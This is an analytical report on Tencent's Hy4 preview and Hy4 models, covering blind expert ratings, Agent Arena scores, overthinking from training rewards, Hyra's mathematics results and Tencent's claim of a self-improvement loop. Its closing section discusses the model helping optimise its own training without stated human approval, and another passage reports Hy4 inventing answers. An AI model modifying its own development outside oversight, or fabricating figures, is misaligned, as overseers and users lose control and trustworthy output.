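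Outsiders cannot confirm the claim about leaderboards. It fits Tencent's choice to build training data around its employees' work, and a company that cared only about rankings would probably not have released a model so slow that it hit time limits. Still, training on software engineering tasks with automatic tests also prepares a model for benchmarks made of such tasks, whatever the developer intends. Hy4's rise from 8.1% to 39.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is better evidence for the team's case than its statement, because an outside tester measured it on a benchmark that is far from saturated.

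## Blind comparisons by human experts

A test script can check whether a program works, but judging whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether a financial report answers the client's question, takes experience. Tencent has run two studies in which professionals rated answers without knowing which model wrote them. In the August engineering study, Hy4 preview's lead over GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was so small that it could have been due to chance. In the November finance study, where most raters came from outside Tencent, the finished Hy4 clearly beat two of the three rivals whose scores the company published.

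### The engineering study

For the first study, 163 experts on Tencent's staff rated the models' outputs on 203 engineering tasks. Tencent reported average scores out of 4: 2.99 for Hy4 preview, 2.94 for Kimi K3 and 2.92 for GLM-5.3. It also counted how often the preview's output beat each rival's:

| Hy4 preview against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 46.8% (95 tasks) | 12.8% (26) | 40.4% (82) |
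| Kimi K3 | 51.2% (104 tasks) | 7.9% (16) | 40.9% (83) |

The Tencent model card gives only percentages. The task counts assume one verdict per task, and all six percentages match a whole number of tasks out of 203. A random percentage would do so only about one time in five, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The preview beat Kimi K3 more often than it beat GLM-5.3, but its lead over Kimi K3 in average score was smaller. Against Kimi K3, it won 21 more tasks than it lost, yet its average lead of 0.05 adds up to about 10 points over 203 tasks. If the experts gave whole-number scores and the higher score won, the preview's average losing margin against Kimi K3 must have been slightly larger than its average winning margin.

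### Could the lead be chance?

A sign test gives a rough answer. It ignores the ties and treats each remaining task as a coin toss between two equally good models. With W wins and L losses, the lead in standard errors is:

z = (W − L) / √(W + L)

GLM-5.3: 13 / √177 = 0.98

Kimi K3: 21 / √187 = 1.54

Two equally good models would produce a lead at least this large, in either direction, about 33% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. These are the p-values, and researchers usually want one below 5% before they rule out chance. The formula is approximate, and an exact coin-toss calculation gives slightly higher values of 37% and 14%. Against GLM-5.3, the preview would have needed about 103 wins and 74 losses to get below 5%.

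Tencent says only that the preview came out "slightly ahead", which is true of these tasks but may not hold for engineering work in general. The word "outperforms" in the headline of Jing Daily's *Tencent touts new AI model it claims outperforms Z.AI, Moonshot* suggests more than the study can support, although the article calls the margin slim.

The test doesn't show that the models are equally good either. Excluding ties, the preview won 53.7% of tasks against GLM-5.3 (95% confidence interval 46% to 61%) and 55.6% against Kimi K3 (48% to 63%), so it could be slightly worse than either model or noticeably better. If 53.7% were its true win rate against GLM-5.3, a study would need about 1,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 670 would be enough for the larger lead over Kimi K3.

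All of this assumes that the tasks are independent, but several could come from the same software project or the same expert. If they came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same group, the study would contain about as much information as 113 independent tasks, and the evidence for a real lead would be even weaker. The two comparisons also probably use the same answers from the preview, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

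Tencent has not published the individual ratings, which could strengthen or weaken the evidence for the leads. The sign test counts narrow and wide wins equally, while the full scores would show the size of each difference. If the scores were whole numbers, the standard error of the difference in averages would be at least 0.065 points, about as large as the leads. Finer scores could make it smaller.

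Ratings from several experts on the same task would also show how often they disagreed. Such disagreement can hide a real difference between models. If one model gave the better answer 60% of the time, but experts recognised it only 75% of the time, that model would win just 55% of the comparisons.

### What blinding leaves out

Hiding the models' names stops raters from favouring Tencent's model out of loyalty, which is important because they all work for Tencent. But Tencent still chose the tasks, the rival models and the raters.

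The choice of tasks may matter most. Tencent trained the preview to make web pages look better and to build playable games from a single request. A set with many such tasks would suit it better than one with mostly database repairs or changes to old banking software. Tencent hasn't published the tasks, so outsiders can't tell what kind of engineering the averages describe or whether the tasks fairly represent its engineers' work.

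The raters also worked for the same company as the people who helped build the training data, and the two groups probably share ideas about how to name variables, how much to comment and when a task is finished. A model that has learned these habits can win a blind comparison even if the rater doesn't guess who made it. Some raters may have guessed, since people who use CodeBuddy every day could recognise the style of a Tencent model.

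Tencent ran the study to check whether developing the model together with CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy had improved the work people do with those tools, and its own staff are good judges of that. Their assessment is less useful to a company with different tools and standards.

Ratings of finished work also may not reflect how long it took to produce. In Vals AI's terminal tests, the preview took nearly twice as long per task as Kimi K3. That difference would matter to an engineer at work, but a rater who sees only the two results would not notice it. Experts reading code can also overlook a bug that an automatic test would catch.

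Most of these influences would help Tencent's model, yet it led by only a few hundredths of a point. The preview therefore seems more likely to do slightly worse against the same rivals elsewhere than slightly better. GLM-5.3's higher score on the Vals AI index is consistent with that. For a team choosing among the three models, price, speed and a trial on its own code are better guides than this study.

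### The finance study

The November study tested the finished Hy4. Tencent's model team ran it with Tencent Financial Technology, the company's financial services arm. The raters were 213 financial professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, and about 70% had more than five years of experience. They judged answers to 579 tasks, and Tencent published these averages:

| Model | Average score | Hy4's lead |
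|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 3.04 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (October version) | 2.97 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.68 | 0.36 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.68 | 0.36 |

The announcement doesn't state the scale, though it is probably out of 4, as in August. It also gives no wins, ties or losses, so a sign test is impossible. A rough calculation can still separate the large leads from the small one. Suppose all four models answered every task and the difference between two models' scores typically varied by about one point from task to task. The standard error of a lead would then be:

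1 / √579 = 0.042 points

Hy4's leads over Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are more than eight standard errors. They would be very unlikely to be due to chance even if similar tasks or repeat raters doubled the standard error. Hy4's lead over DeepSeek's model is only 1.7 standard errors, so the two models could easily be equally good.

This study is better than the first because nearly three-quarters of the raters had no obvious reason to share Tencent's working habits, and almost three times as many tasks should make random error about 40% smaller. Tencent could easily make it more convincing by publishing the outside raters' scores separately. If the 153 outsiders ranked the models in the same order as the other 60 raters, staff preferences probably wouldn't explain the result.

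The choice of tasks remains a problem. Tencent trained Hy4 on thousands of simulated workspaces and tens of thousands of tasks drawn from real financial work, including fund research, securities analysis and quantitative investing. It has not explained how it kept the 579 test tasks separate from this material. Even without direct overlap, test tasks from the same kinds of workflow would favour a model trained on such work. People who do the same work would benefit from that training, but the advantage may not carry over to other financial jobs.

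Outside results give some reason for caution about Hy4's large lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro in this study. Kimi beat Hy4 by about three points on Vals AI's general index, so the lead here must come from a particular strength in finance, the design of the study, or both. Vals AI's finance tests don't show which, because Hy4 did well on one and poorly on another.

The published scores also cover only open-weight models. The Hy team says Hy4 is still well behind the best closed models, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯混元团队称Hy4跻身最强开源模型队列* (2026). The ranking would therefore be of little help to a bank that can use any model and is deciding whether to choose Hy4. The study is more relevant to a bank that has to keep its data on its own servers.

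### One financial report in detail

Average scores don't show what kinds of mistakes a model makes. In *Hy4发布，我们让它写了份腾讯研报*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, 李 (2026) had Hy4 write an investment report on Tencent's own shares. The job took nearly two hours in WorkBuddy, produced several error messages and used up the free allowance. The finished report was strongly positive about the shares.

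Part of its argument concerned free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid for its operations and investments. The reported figure was minus 13.8 billion yuan. The model pointed out that Tencent had prepaid 51.4 billion yuan for computing power, and added that back:

−13.8 + 51.4 = 37.6 billion yuan

The sum is correct, and the model separated a large prepayment from ordinary spending, as a good analyst would. But the positive figure is a guide to Tencent's future only if such payments are temporary. If Tencent has to keep buying computing power on that scale to compete in AI, the payments are a normal cost of business. The model's answer did list results that would change its conclusion, such as growth in core operating profit falling below 5%.

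The report also omitted Tencent's announcement of Hy4 that day. When the journalist asked about the launch, the model acknowledged the omission and suggested checking company announcements before finishing such reports. It left its conclusion unchanged because the launch did not alter any number in its forecast. 李 thought the report could pass for the work of a professional institution. Omissions are harder to spot in a report that looks professional, so a reviewer should check the sources and dates as well as the calculations.

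Hy4 also often makes up answers, a weakness that could be more serious in finance. When it did not know an answer in Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, it gave one anyway 89% of the time, according to the DoNews columnist 数智奔流 (2026) in *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？*. An analyst may build a whole valuation on an invented figure, but could have worked around one marked "not found".

### What this means for the preview

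The finance study did not include the preview, and the preview's score of 2.99 in August can't be compared with Hy4's 3.04 in November. GLM-5.3 was in both studies and its average fell from 2.92 to 2.68, so the tasks and raters affect scores by much more than the 0.05 points between the preview and Hy4.

The most direct comparison of the two models on financial work comes from the financial AI company Rabyte. Hy4 scored 12.03 percentage points higher than the preview on Rabyte's internal Investment Research Agent Benchmark. Tencent reported the gain but not the scores, so the gain's practical value is hard to judge. A 12-point gain would remove a fifth of the failures if the preview scored 40%, but three-fifths if it scored 80%.

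Either would be a substantial improvement, and it fits the extra financial training Tencent describes for Hy4. In Tencent's internal tests, errors from unsupported assumptions also fell from 23.1% with the preview to 5.6% with Hy4. These errors are especially harmful in financial models, where one invented growth rate can affect every later year of a forecast.

Tencent advertised better financial analysis when it launched the preview, but it published no expert ratings of that work. The Rabyte result suggests that the preview was well behind Hy4. The preview was not in the November study, so it is unclear whether it would have finished above or below Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. Since Hy4 should run on similar hardware, a finance team has little reason to keep using the preview.

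## How the model does in real use

Tencent chose the tasks in both of its expert studies, whereas users choose them on Agent Arena, a public leaderboard. In November, Hy4 preview scored slightly above the average model on Agent Arena, and the finished Hy4 did clearly better. The scores don't count waiting time, so they may understate two faults Tencent has admitted in the preview, which reasons for too long and checks its own work too often.

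### How Agent Arena measures a model

The evaluation company Arena launched Agent Mode and its leaderboard in June 2026. Agent Mode is a service on Arena's website where people can give an AI agent a job, such as fixing a program, researching a question or writing a report. In one early week, users set 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category (17.5%), followed by research (10.8%) and planning (10.6%). Agents used tools about 16 times in the average session, and 8% of sessions ended with at least a million tokens of input, so some people need a context window as long as Hy4 preview's.

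The site picks a model at random for each session and records five signals:

- Confirmed success: whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints.
- Steerability: whether the user accepts the agent's fix after pointing out a mistake.
- Bash recovery: how many more commands the agent needs after one of its terminal commands fails.
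- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena then estimates the effect of using a particular model:

effect = average result with this model − average result if all models had equal shares of the sessions

The headline score, "net improvement", is the average of the five effects. Random assignment prevents any model from systematically getting easier tasks or more patient users, so with enough sessions, a lasting difference in results must come from the models.

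The site doesn't give all models equal shares of sessions, so Arena corrects for this with weights. In a pool of 20 models, for example, each should count for 5% of the baseline. If the site sends 10% of sessions to a new model, each of those sessions counts half as much. Recent sessions also count for more than old ones.

"Net improvement" therefore compares a model with the average model in the pool, not with the developer's previous model. The 18 entries on Arena's first leaderboard ranged from +10.7% for GPT-5.5 on its high setting to −25.1% for Grok 4.3. They averaged −0.4%, close to the zero that the definition implies.

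A model's score can also fall when the model hasn't changed. Suppose three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. The average is 60%, so the best model scores +10. If a fourth model with a success rate of 80% joins, the average rises to 65% and the 70% model's score drops to +5.

### The preview's score and Hy4's

This probably explains why Chinese news reports give two different scores for the preview. On 4 November, 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the news site ifeng, gave the preview +5.4% and 10th place. Two days later, the same desk's *Arena最新榜单* (2026) gave it +1.1% and 25th place.

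| | Net improvement | Place | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview, as reported on 4 November | +5.4% | 10th | $0.26 |
| Hy4 preview, as compared with Hy4 | +1.1% | 25th | – |
| Hy4, first result | +4.7% | 14th | $0.55 |
| Hy4, 6 November | +5.4% | 13th | $0.57 |

The first row most likely comes from an older leaderboard. Its best open-weight model was Kimi K3, at +6.6%, whereas the later reports compare Hy4 with the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. The preview's score fell as stronger models joined and raised the average. The tasks may also have changed. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Agent Mode was connected to GitHub, where programmers store their code, in late August, and to email and calendars in late October.

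The fairest comparison between the two Tencent models is therefore +1.1% against +4.7%, which Arena published together. The further rise to +5.4% is too small to mean much. The standard error for that signal would be about half a percentage point even if all of Hy4's roughly 12,000 sessions had produced a clear success or failure, and it is larger in practice because many users never click either button.

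The scores for the separate signals have the same problem:

| Signal | Preview, older leaderboard | Hy4, first result | Hy4's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | +12% | +8.7% | 11th |
| Praise versus complaint | +9% | +3.8% | 18th |
| Steerability | – | +5.7% | 14th |
| Recovery from command errors | +7.5% | +6.2% | 20th |

When Arena compared the two models directly on command errors, Hy4 came 20th and the preview 41st. The preview appears to beat Hy4 on all three signals for which both have a score, but it was compared against a weaker set of models.

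The table leaves out the fifth signal, tool hallucination, but the other figures allow an estimate for Hy4. If the headline score of 4.7 is a plain average, the five effects must add up to 5 × 4.7 = 23.5. The four in the table add up to 24.4, which leaves about −1 for tool hallucination. Hy4 would then be slightly more likely than the average model to call a tool that doesn't exist.

Hy4's lead over the preview is much smaller here than on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it solved nearly five times as many tasks. This may be partly because many everyday jobs are easy enough for both models. Hy4 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Agent Arena, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had beaten it by 24 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A team that mostly wants reports and small programs may find Hy4 better than Kimi, but one that needs long, difficult terminal work probably won't.

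### Fifth laboratory, 13th model

Arena also announced that Tencent ranked fifth in the world among laboratories and was the only Chinese company in the top five. Hy4 ranked 13th among individual models.

The rankings of models and laboratories differ because the leading companies each have several entries. In June, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic models held the first seven places. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was eighth, so if Arena ranks laboratories by their best model, Zhipu would have been third. The ranking of models is more useful to someone choosing a model.

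Hy4 does better on cost. Its median task cost $0.57, compared with $1.47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its highest setting. Hy4 was on the leaderboard's "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other model scored higher for the same price or less. But it cost more than twice as much per task as the preview. Either Hy4's tokens cost more, it used more of them, or users gave it bigger tasks.

These costs apply to Arena's own harness. In a separate study of 21 combinations of coding models and harnesses, Arena found that the harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. A CodeBuddy user could pay quite a different amount for the same job.

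### What users can't judge

A user's approval doesn't prove that the work is right, because someone who can't program may approve code with a serious bug. This probably matters in practice. In Arena's June data, when a request had several parts, agents left one incomplete 34% of the time and silently dropped one 8% of the time. Those figures cover all models, not just Tencent's.

None of the five signals measures how long the user waited, either. A slow model loses points only if the user complains about the delay or rejects the result because of it. The preview could therefore score fairly well on Agent Arena even though it timed out on many tasks in the outside terminal tests.

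Arena changed its signals on 18 November and introduced a new index, so later scores may not be comparable with any of these.

### CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy

Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy let people use Hy4 preview without handling the model files. CodeBuddy's agent helps programmers by reading a project, editing the code and running commands. WorkBuddy does similar work with office files. A user can select part of a Word, Excel or PowerPoint document and describe a change, and the agent edits only that part and keeps the formatting.

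WorkBuddy has three modes, according to Towson, a business consultant who has done paid work for Tencent in the past year. In "Ask", the agent answers questions and doesn't change files. In "Plan", it proposes changes and waits for approval. In "Craft", the default for editing documents, it makes the changes directly. An enterprise edition adds shared projects, in which employees and agents pass work to each other, and agents that run around the clock.

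The clearest example of Tencent's "co-design" of the model and these products is a joint update that the model team and the WorkBuddy team announced on 7 September, ten days after launch. IT之家's *腾讯混元：Hy4 preview 模型升级，显著降低任务轮次及输入输出 Token 消耗* (2026) reports that the update was meant to reduce overlong reasoning and excessive checking. A company that sells only a model would have had to wait for its customers to report such problems, and it could not have changed their harness.

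Tencent offered the preview free in both products for the first two weeks. More than 5,000 API users were queuing on launch day, according to 字母榜's *Hy4Preview，更“姚顺雨”了* (2026), and within three days WorkBuddy had urgently added computing capacity for the model. WorkBuddy warned that queues could still form at busy times because it had too few high-end chips, and recommended that users switch to Hy3 while waiting. The queues are evidence of interest, but they are weak evidence of how many people would pay, because the trial was free and the hardware was limited.

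Figures for the products are also a poor guide to use of the model:

- WorkBuddy had about 20 million monthly users in June, according to both 字母榜 and Towson. That was two months before the preview came out. Towson describes this as more than ByteDance's Trae and Alibaba's QoderWork combined, but the figures he gives for those two add up to 20.7 million.
- Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, called WorkBuddy the most popular service of its kind in China by daily active accounts. This is a company claim from the first quarter, so it also predates the preview.
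- Tencent says WorkBuddy's gross margin is similar to that of its cloud business, though it is still subsidising users to gain scale.
- The Tencent model in OpenRouter's top five in mid-July must have been an earlier one.

Tencent's Hugging Face page showed 2,123 downloads of the preview's standard version in a month. That is a small number for a well-known model, but few people have room for 1.56 terabytes of files. The count also excludes the 8-bit version and downloads from three other sites.

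### Three hands-on tests

In an early test, the Chinese technology publication 光子星球 gave the preview Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy and a technology company's annual report, which together took up about 930,000 tokens, or 89% of the context window (*腾讯混元Hy4 preview首发实测*, 2026). The tester asked for at least five passages in which the character Luo Ji mentions the "dark forest", with their chapters, and asked whether the annual report's investment strategy contained similarly cautious language. After about nine minutes, the preview listed eight passages with their chapters, and the tester judged them accurate.

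This is encouraging but only weak evidence about the model's attention. The trilogy is famous, so the model may have learned about these scenes in training. The test also ran in WorkBuddy, where an agent can search a file for a phrase instead of reading all of it. The tester checked whether the listed passages were right, but not how many the model had missed. A stronger test would use an unpublished document and turn off the search tools.

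光子星球 also tried the preview on code, data analysis, a game prototype and a research paper. It found the results usable but noted some instability and long delays while the model reasoned.

On launch day, APPSO (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, asked the model for a playable 3D moon base where the player drives a rover around craters to deliver three boxes of equipment. It judged the preview still some way behind the best models. The review covered only a handful of prompts, and others might have given a different impression.

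Willison used a single prompt, his usual request for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, written as code. The preview produced a tidy picture with the pelican's feet on the pedals. In its reasoning, the model also considered details that Willison had not asked for. It decided that a helmet or cycling cap might hide the head, then rejected sunglasses and water. These deliberations did not change the picture.

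### How a model learns to overthink

Unnecessary checking matters more when the model works as an agent than when it only adds a few sentences about sunglasses. An agent with this habit reruns a test that has already passed, or reopens a finished spreadsheet to confirm a total for the third time.

Reinforcement learning can easily produce such behaviour. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem correctly 80% of the time, and each check of its work finds and fixes a quarter of the remaining errors:

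| Number of checks | Chance of a correct answer | Gain from the last check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | – |
| 1 | 85.0% | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 88.8% | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 91.6% | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 93.7% | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 95.3% | 1.6 points |

If training rewards only correct answers, another check is always worth making, however little it improves accuracy. Training also reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including those that contributed nothing.

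One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each check. With a penalty equal to 2 percentage points, the model in the example should stop after four checks. On an easy problem that it already gets right 98% of the time, the first check adds only half a percentage point, so it shouldn't check at all. But if the model can't tell easy problems from hard ones, it will keep checking easy work or stop too early on hard work. A larger penalty would reduce unnecessary checks but also remove some that catch mistakes.

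This explanation is general, and Tencent hasn't disclosed the rewards it used for the preview. 翔哥 (2026), a commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues more specifically that Tencent put its post-training effort into tool use for WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, and left the model undisciplined in long reasoning. His evidence is that the preview improved much less over Hy3 in mathematics and pure reasoning than in work with tools. That fits his theory, but the mathematics tests could also have been harder to improve on.

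### What the extra reasoning costs

For a single user, the main drawback of unnecessary output is the wait. The outside terminal tests imply that the preview generated at most about 41 tokens per second. At that speed, 10,000 unnecessary tokens take at least four minutes but cost only 2.5 cents. An unnecessary check by an agent also resends the whole conversation. For a 100,000-token history, this adds 0.4 cents if the provider has cached it, or 8 cents if not.

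Unnecessary tokens are a bigger problem for Tencent, because the company was short of chips. If a third of the model's tokens were unnecessary, removing them would let the same servers handle 50% more work. That may be one reason the fix came so soon after the launch queues.

IT之家 reported that the September update significantly reduced the number of steps per task and the tokens used, but gave no figures. It also didn't say whether the teams had changed the model, the harness or both. If Tencent changed only the version in its own products, people who had downloaded the weights in August would have kept the old behaviour.

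During a Reddit Q&A with Yao and his team on 21 November, one user complained that Hy4 still sometimes took too long to reason. According to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks*, the team replied that it had built Hy4 for maximum intelligence, and that overthinking was a known issue and the hardest behaviour to fix in post-training.

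Few other users have complained in public about long reasoning. About two months after launch, Tencent's Hugging Face page listed 12 discussions, and none had a title about it. Most were about benchmark results, compressed versions and the model's size or design. But people who post there tend to be interested in running the model themselves, so WorkBuddy users tired of waiting would probably have complained elsewhere.

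### Turning the reasoning off

Developers can avoid the delay by choosing "no_think", which makes the model answer directly, instead of "high". The preview has no setting in between. Tencent recommends "high" for mathematics, coding and other complex tasks, but "no_think" should be good enough for reformatting a table or translating a paragraph. A harness could set the mode for each request, although it would sometimes set the wrong one.

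Tencent Cloud's API has a similar on-off switch, with reasoning on by default for both Hy3 and the preview. Developers who switched between the two models through that API would have seen the same default, unlike those who ran the downloaded models.

Users pay for reasoning tokens as output, so the default reasoning setting is worth checking even for simple requests. In one example in Tencent Cloud's instructions for the preview's API, a short self-introduction uses 221 output tokens, 175 of them for reasoning. The example may come from another model, but the billing works the same way.

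The team said it had transferred Hy4's abilities to a smaller model, Hy4 flash, and used reinforcement learning to keep the reasoning shorter. Someone who likes Hy4's answers but finds it too slow could try the same tasks on both models and compare the time taken and the number of corrections needed.

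## Research results and the model's part in its own development

Tencent's most convincing research results are in mathematics, where outsiders can check the proofs. The best-documented one came from Hy3, but Hy4 preview has a substantial result in geometry. The claim that Hy4 preview took part in a loop of self-improvement has much less support. It rests mainly on a 31.8% gain in serving throughput, which makes the model cheaper to run but not more capable.

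### How Hyra works

Both mathematical results involved Hyra, short for Hunyuan Research Agent, which Tencent released on 21 July 2026. Hyra is built around a harness, so it needs a language model to supply the ideas. It suits problems in which a computer can score an answer, and it works in a loop:

1. The model proposes a solution, such as a program or a formula.
2. Hyra runs the solution and scores it.
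3. Hyra records the attempt and its score.
4. The model uses the record of earlier attempts to propose something better.

The steps run as a "producer-consumer" pipeline, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯发布科学发现智能体Hyra-1.0* (2026). Producers add proposals to a queue while consumers test those already in it, so neither has to wait for the other.

Tencent Hy (2026) said in its launch post that Hyra was built to "recursively improve solutions". Hyra's loop improves a program or formula but does not change the weights of the model that writes it. Chinese reports made the broader claim that Hyra was capable of recursive self-improvement.

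Tencent launched Hyra with results from many fields, including these:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible | 76.4 seconds, a record |
| Improve the best known answers to 55 open mathematical problems | Improved 29 |
| Find a formula for sunspots from data for 1749–1932 | Explained 77% of the variation over almost a century of later data |
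| Route operations on a 20-qubit IBM quantum computer | 44.4% more efficient than SABRE, a standard method |
| Design molecules that block PARP1, a target for cancer drugs | Higher combined score for binding and drug-likeness than olaparib, an approved drug |

The value of a result depends on how well its score measures the real goal. In the training race, the score is the time taken, which is exactly what the researchers want to reduce. A molecule's score is only a prediction until a laboratory tests the molecule, and a program that tries thousands of candidates tends to find some that score well because of errors in the scoring. All these results predate the release of Hy4 preview.

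### Sums and differences

The best-documented result concerns finite sets of whole numbers. The sumset of a set A, written A + A, contains every number you can make by adding two members of A, including a member to itself. The difference set, A − A, contains every number you can make by subtracting one member from another. For A = {0, 1, 3}:

A + A = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, which has 6 members

A − A = {−3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3}, which has 7 members

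Differences usually outnumber sums because 3 − 1 and 1 − 3 are different numbers, while 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 are the same. But there are exceptions. The mathematician John Conway found that {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 sums and only 25 differences.

How far can the sums get ahead? Lin and Li (2026), in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, compare the size of each new set with the size of A:

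σ = |A + A| / |A|

δ = |A − A| / |A|

C = log σ / log δ

The vertical bars mean the number of members. The exponent C is the power to which δ must be raised to give σ, so C = 2 would mean that σ is the square of δ. C is 0.82 for {0, 1, 3} and 1.034 for Conway's set. Mathematicians already knew that C cannot exceed 2, but the best sets they had found gave values barely above 1.1.

| Date | Construction | C |
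|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Freiman and Pigarev | 1.060 |
| 2013 | Penman and Wells | 1.126 |
| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search system | 1.122 |
| April 2026 | SimpleTES, an AI search method | 1.145 |
| July 2026 | Hyra with Hy3, searching for individual sets | About 1.21 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with human guidance | 1.285 |
| July 2026 | Lin and Li's family of sets, found by Hyra with Hy3 | Approaches 2 |

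Lin and Li proved that, for every positive even number K, their construction gives a set with C greater than 2K / (K + 3). C is therefore above 1.33 for K = 6 and above 1.94 for K = 100. No set reaches 2, but sets in this family come arbitrarily close to it, so no upper bound below 2 can be correct.

The construction starts with the digits 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 on a clock with 12 hours. Adding two of these digits can give any hour, but subtracting one from another never gives 6. The construction then forms longer numbers in base 12 using only those six digits. On the correspondingly larger clock, sums still reach every position, but the share reached by differences falls from 92% with one digit to 88% with two and 0.3% with 176.

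The second ingredient is a clock with s² positions, where s = 2ᴷ + 1. Every position is the sum of a number below s and a multiple of s, just as every number below 100 is some units plus some tens. So 2s − 1 positions are enough to reach all s² by addition.

The final set combines the two. It has a complete block of numbers at position zero and a sparse pattern, made from the six digits, at each of the other 2s − 2 positions. Adding two sparse patterns fills a whole block, so the sums fill all s² blocks. Subtracting them leaves most blocks nearly empty, and only about 2s are full. This gives σ > s² and δ < 5s, so:

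C > log(s²) / log(5s)

As s grows, the factor of 5 matters less and the ratio approaches 2.

These sets are too large for a computer to list. Even the one for K = 6 has about 10¹⁹⁰ members. SimpleTES scores an explicit list of numbers, so it could not have tested such a set. Lin and Li got around this by letting the agents describe constructions and argue for them in words, a human contribution that was probably essential.

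### Who did what in the proof

Lin works at Tencent and Li at Carnegie Mellon University. After they changed the format, Hyra ran with Hy3 for about 24 hours and produced the construction, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluated the proposals. Lin and Li then checked the construction and proof, corrected the explanation and wrote the final argument by hand. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

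The theorem is therefore secure, but it's less clear how much of the credit belongs to Hy3. The ideas came mostly from Hy3 if GPT-5.6 Sol returned only a score, but GPT-5.6 Sol may have supplied some of them if it returned detailed criticism. Running the same loop with Hy3 as its own judge, and again with GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, would help separate their contributions. Lin and Li also tested Claude Fable 5, which reached only 1.113, but they don't describe giving it the same loop, judge and running time.

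### Hy4 preview's result in geometry

Hy4 preview's main research result is also in mathematics and concerns bodies of constant width. If you place such a body between two parallel plates that touch it, the plates are the same distance apart whichever way you turn the body. A ball has this property, but so do some less regular shapes with smaller volumes. The Blaschke–Lebesgue problem is to find the smallest possible volume for a given width.

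In two dimensions, the answer is the Reuleaux triangle, a triangle with bulging sides. In three dimensions, the leading candidates since 1934 have been two rounded tetrahedra named after Ernst Meissner. At width 1, each has a volume of about 0.41986, compared with 0.52360 for a ball. Proving that no such body is smaller means raising the lower bound, the volume below which none can exist, to 0.41986.

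| Result | Lower bound at width 1 |
|---|---|
| Chakerian, 1966 | 0.36492 |
| Nishioka, June 2026 | 0.38080 |
| Hyra with Hy4 preview, August 2026 | 0.41104 |
| Jiang, October 2026 | 0.41275 |
| Volume of the Meissner tetrahedra | 0.41986 |

*An Improved Lower Bound for the Three-Dimensional Blaschke–Lebesgue Problem* (Nishioka, 2026) raised the bound in June, and the August result closed 77% of the remaining gap. Tencent called the rest the last 2% before a proof. That 2% is a difference in volume, and the share of the difficulty that remains could be much larger. Even a bound of 0.4198 would still allow a shape slightly smaller than Meissner's, and ruling that out might take a new idea.

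Hyra's method puts the body inside the smallest ball that contains it. At width 1, that ball has a radius between 0.5 and about 0.612. Wherever the body touches the ball, there is another point of the body one unit away, on the far side of the centre, because the body has constant width. These pairs of points limit how the body can bulge or flatten near them, and therefore how small its volume can be. The argument gives a lower bound of 0.40412 without a computer, and a finite computer calculation in exact fractions raises it to 0.41104.

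The best check on Hyra's bound is Jiang (2026), *A 0.41275 lower bound for the three-dimensional Blaschke-Lebesgue problem*, which proves a higher bound without computer calculation. Jiang used part of Hyra's method where the surrounding ball is smaller, and a new argument where it is close to its largest possible size. The higher bound implies Hyra's, so Hyra's bound no longer depends on the calculation in exact fractions, though it still depends on the part of the method that Jiang reused. Jiang did some of the work at the AI company Axiom Math and had help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

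A mathematician outside Tencent built on the method within about two months, which is good evidence that it contains a useful idea. It is less clear how much of the idea came from the model. The manuscript, dated 15 August, lists Hyra as its author. In its launch announcement, Tencent credits Hy4 preview "with Hyra" but doesn't describe what people did, for example whether they chose the problem, suggested an approach or repaired the proof.

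The launch statement also lists improvements in molecular dynamics, which simulates the movement of atoms, and condensed-matter physics, which studies solids and liquids. Tencent gives no task, result or comparison for either field, so neither claim can be assessed. It could support the molecular dynamics claim by naming the material, explaining who set up the simulation and comparing the prediction with a measurement. In AI research, Tencent gives a number only for the work on Hy4 preview's own serving software.

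### The "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop"

Tencent says Hy4 preview took part in the automated optimisation of training methods, data strategies, evaluation frameworks and low-level operators, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on its chips. The model proposed changes, ran experiments and used the resulting code and logs in the next round. Tencent calls this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop".

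The company reports no separate result for training methods, data or evaluation. It doesn't say how many of the model's proposals worked, or whether any of them went into the main training run. It also doesn't say who chose the goals or who approved the changes.

Hy4 preview couldn't have planned the start of its own pre-training, because it didn't exist yet. An early version could have helped with post-training, evaluation and serving, or run small experiments whose lessons Tencent applied later. Any of these would fit the claim that the model contributed to its own development, but some would matter much more than others.

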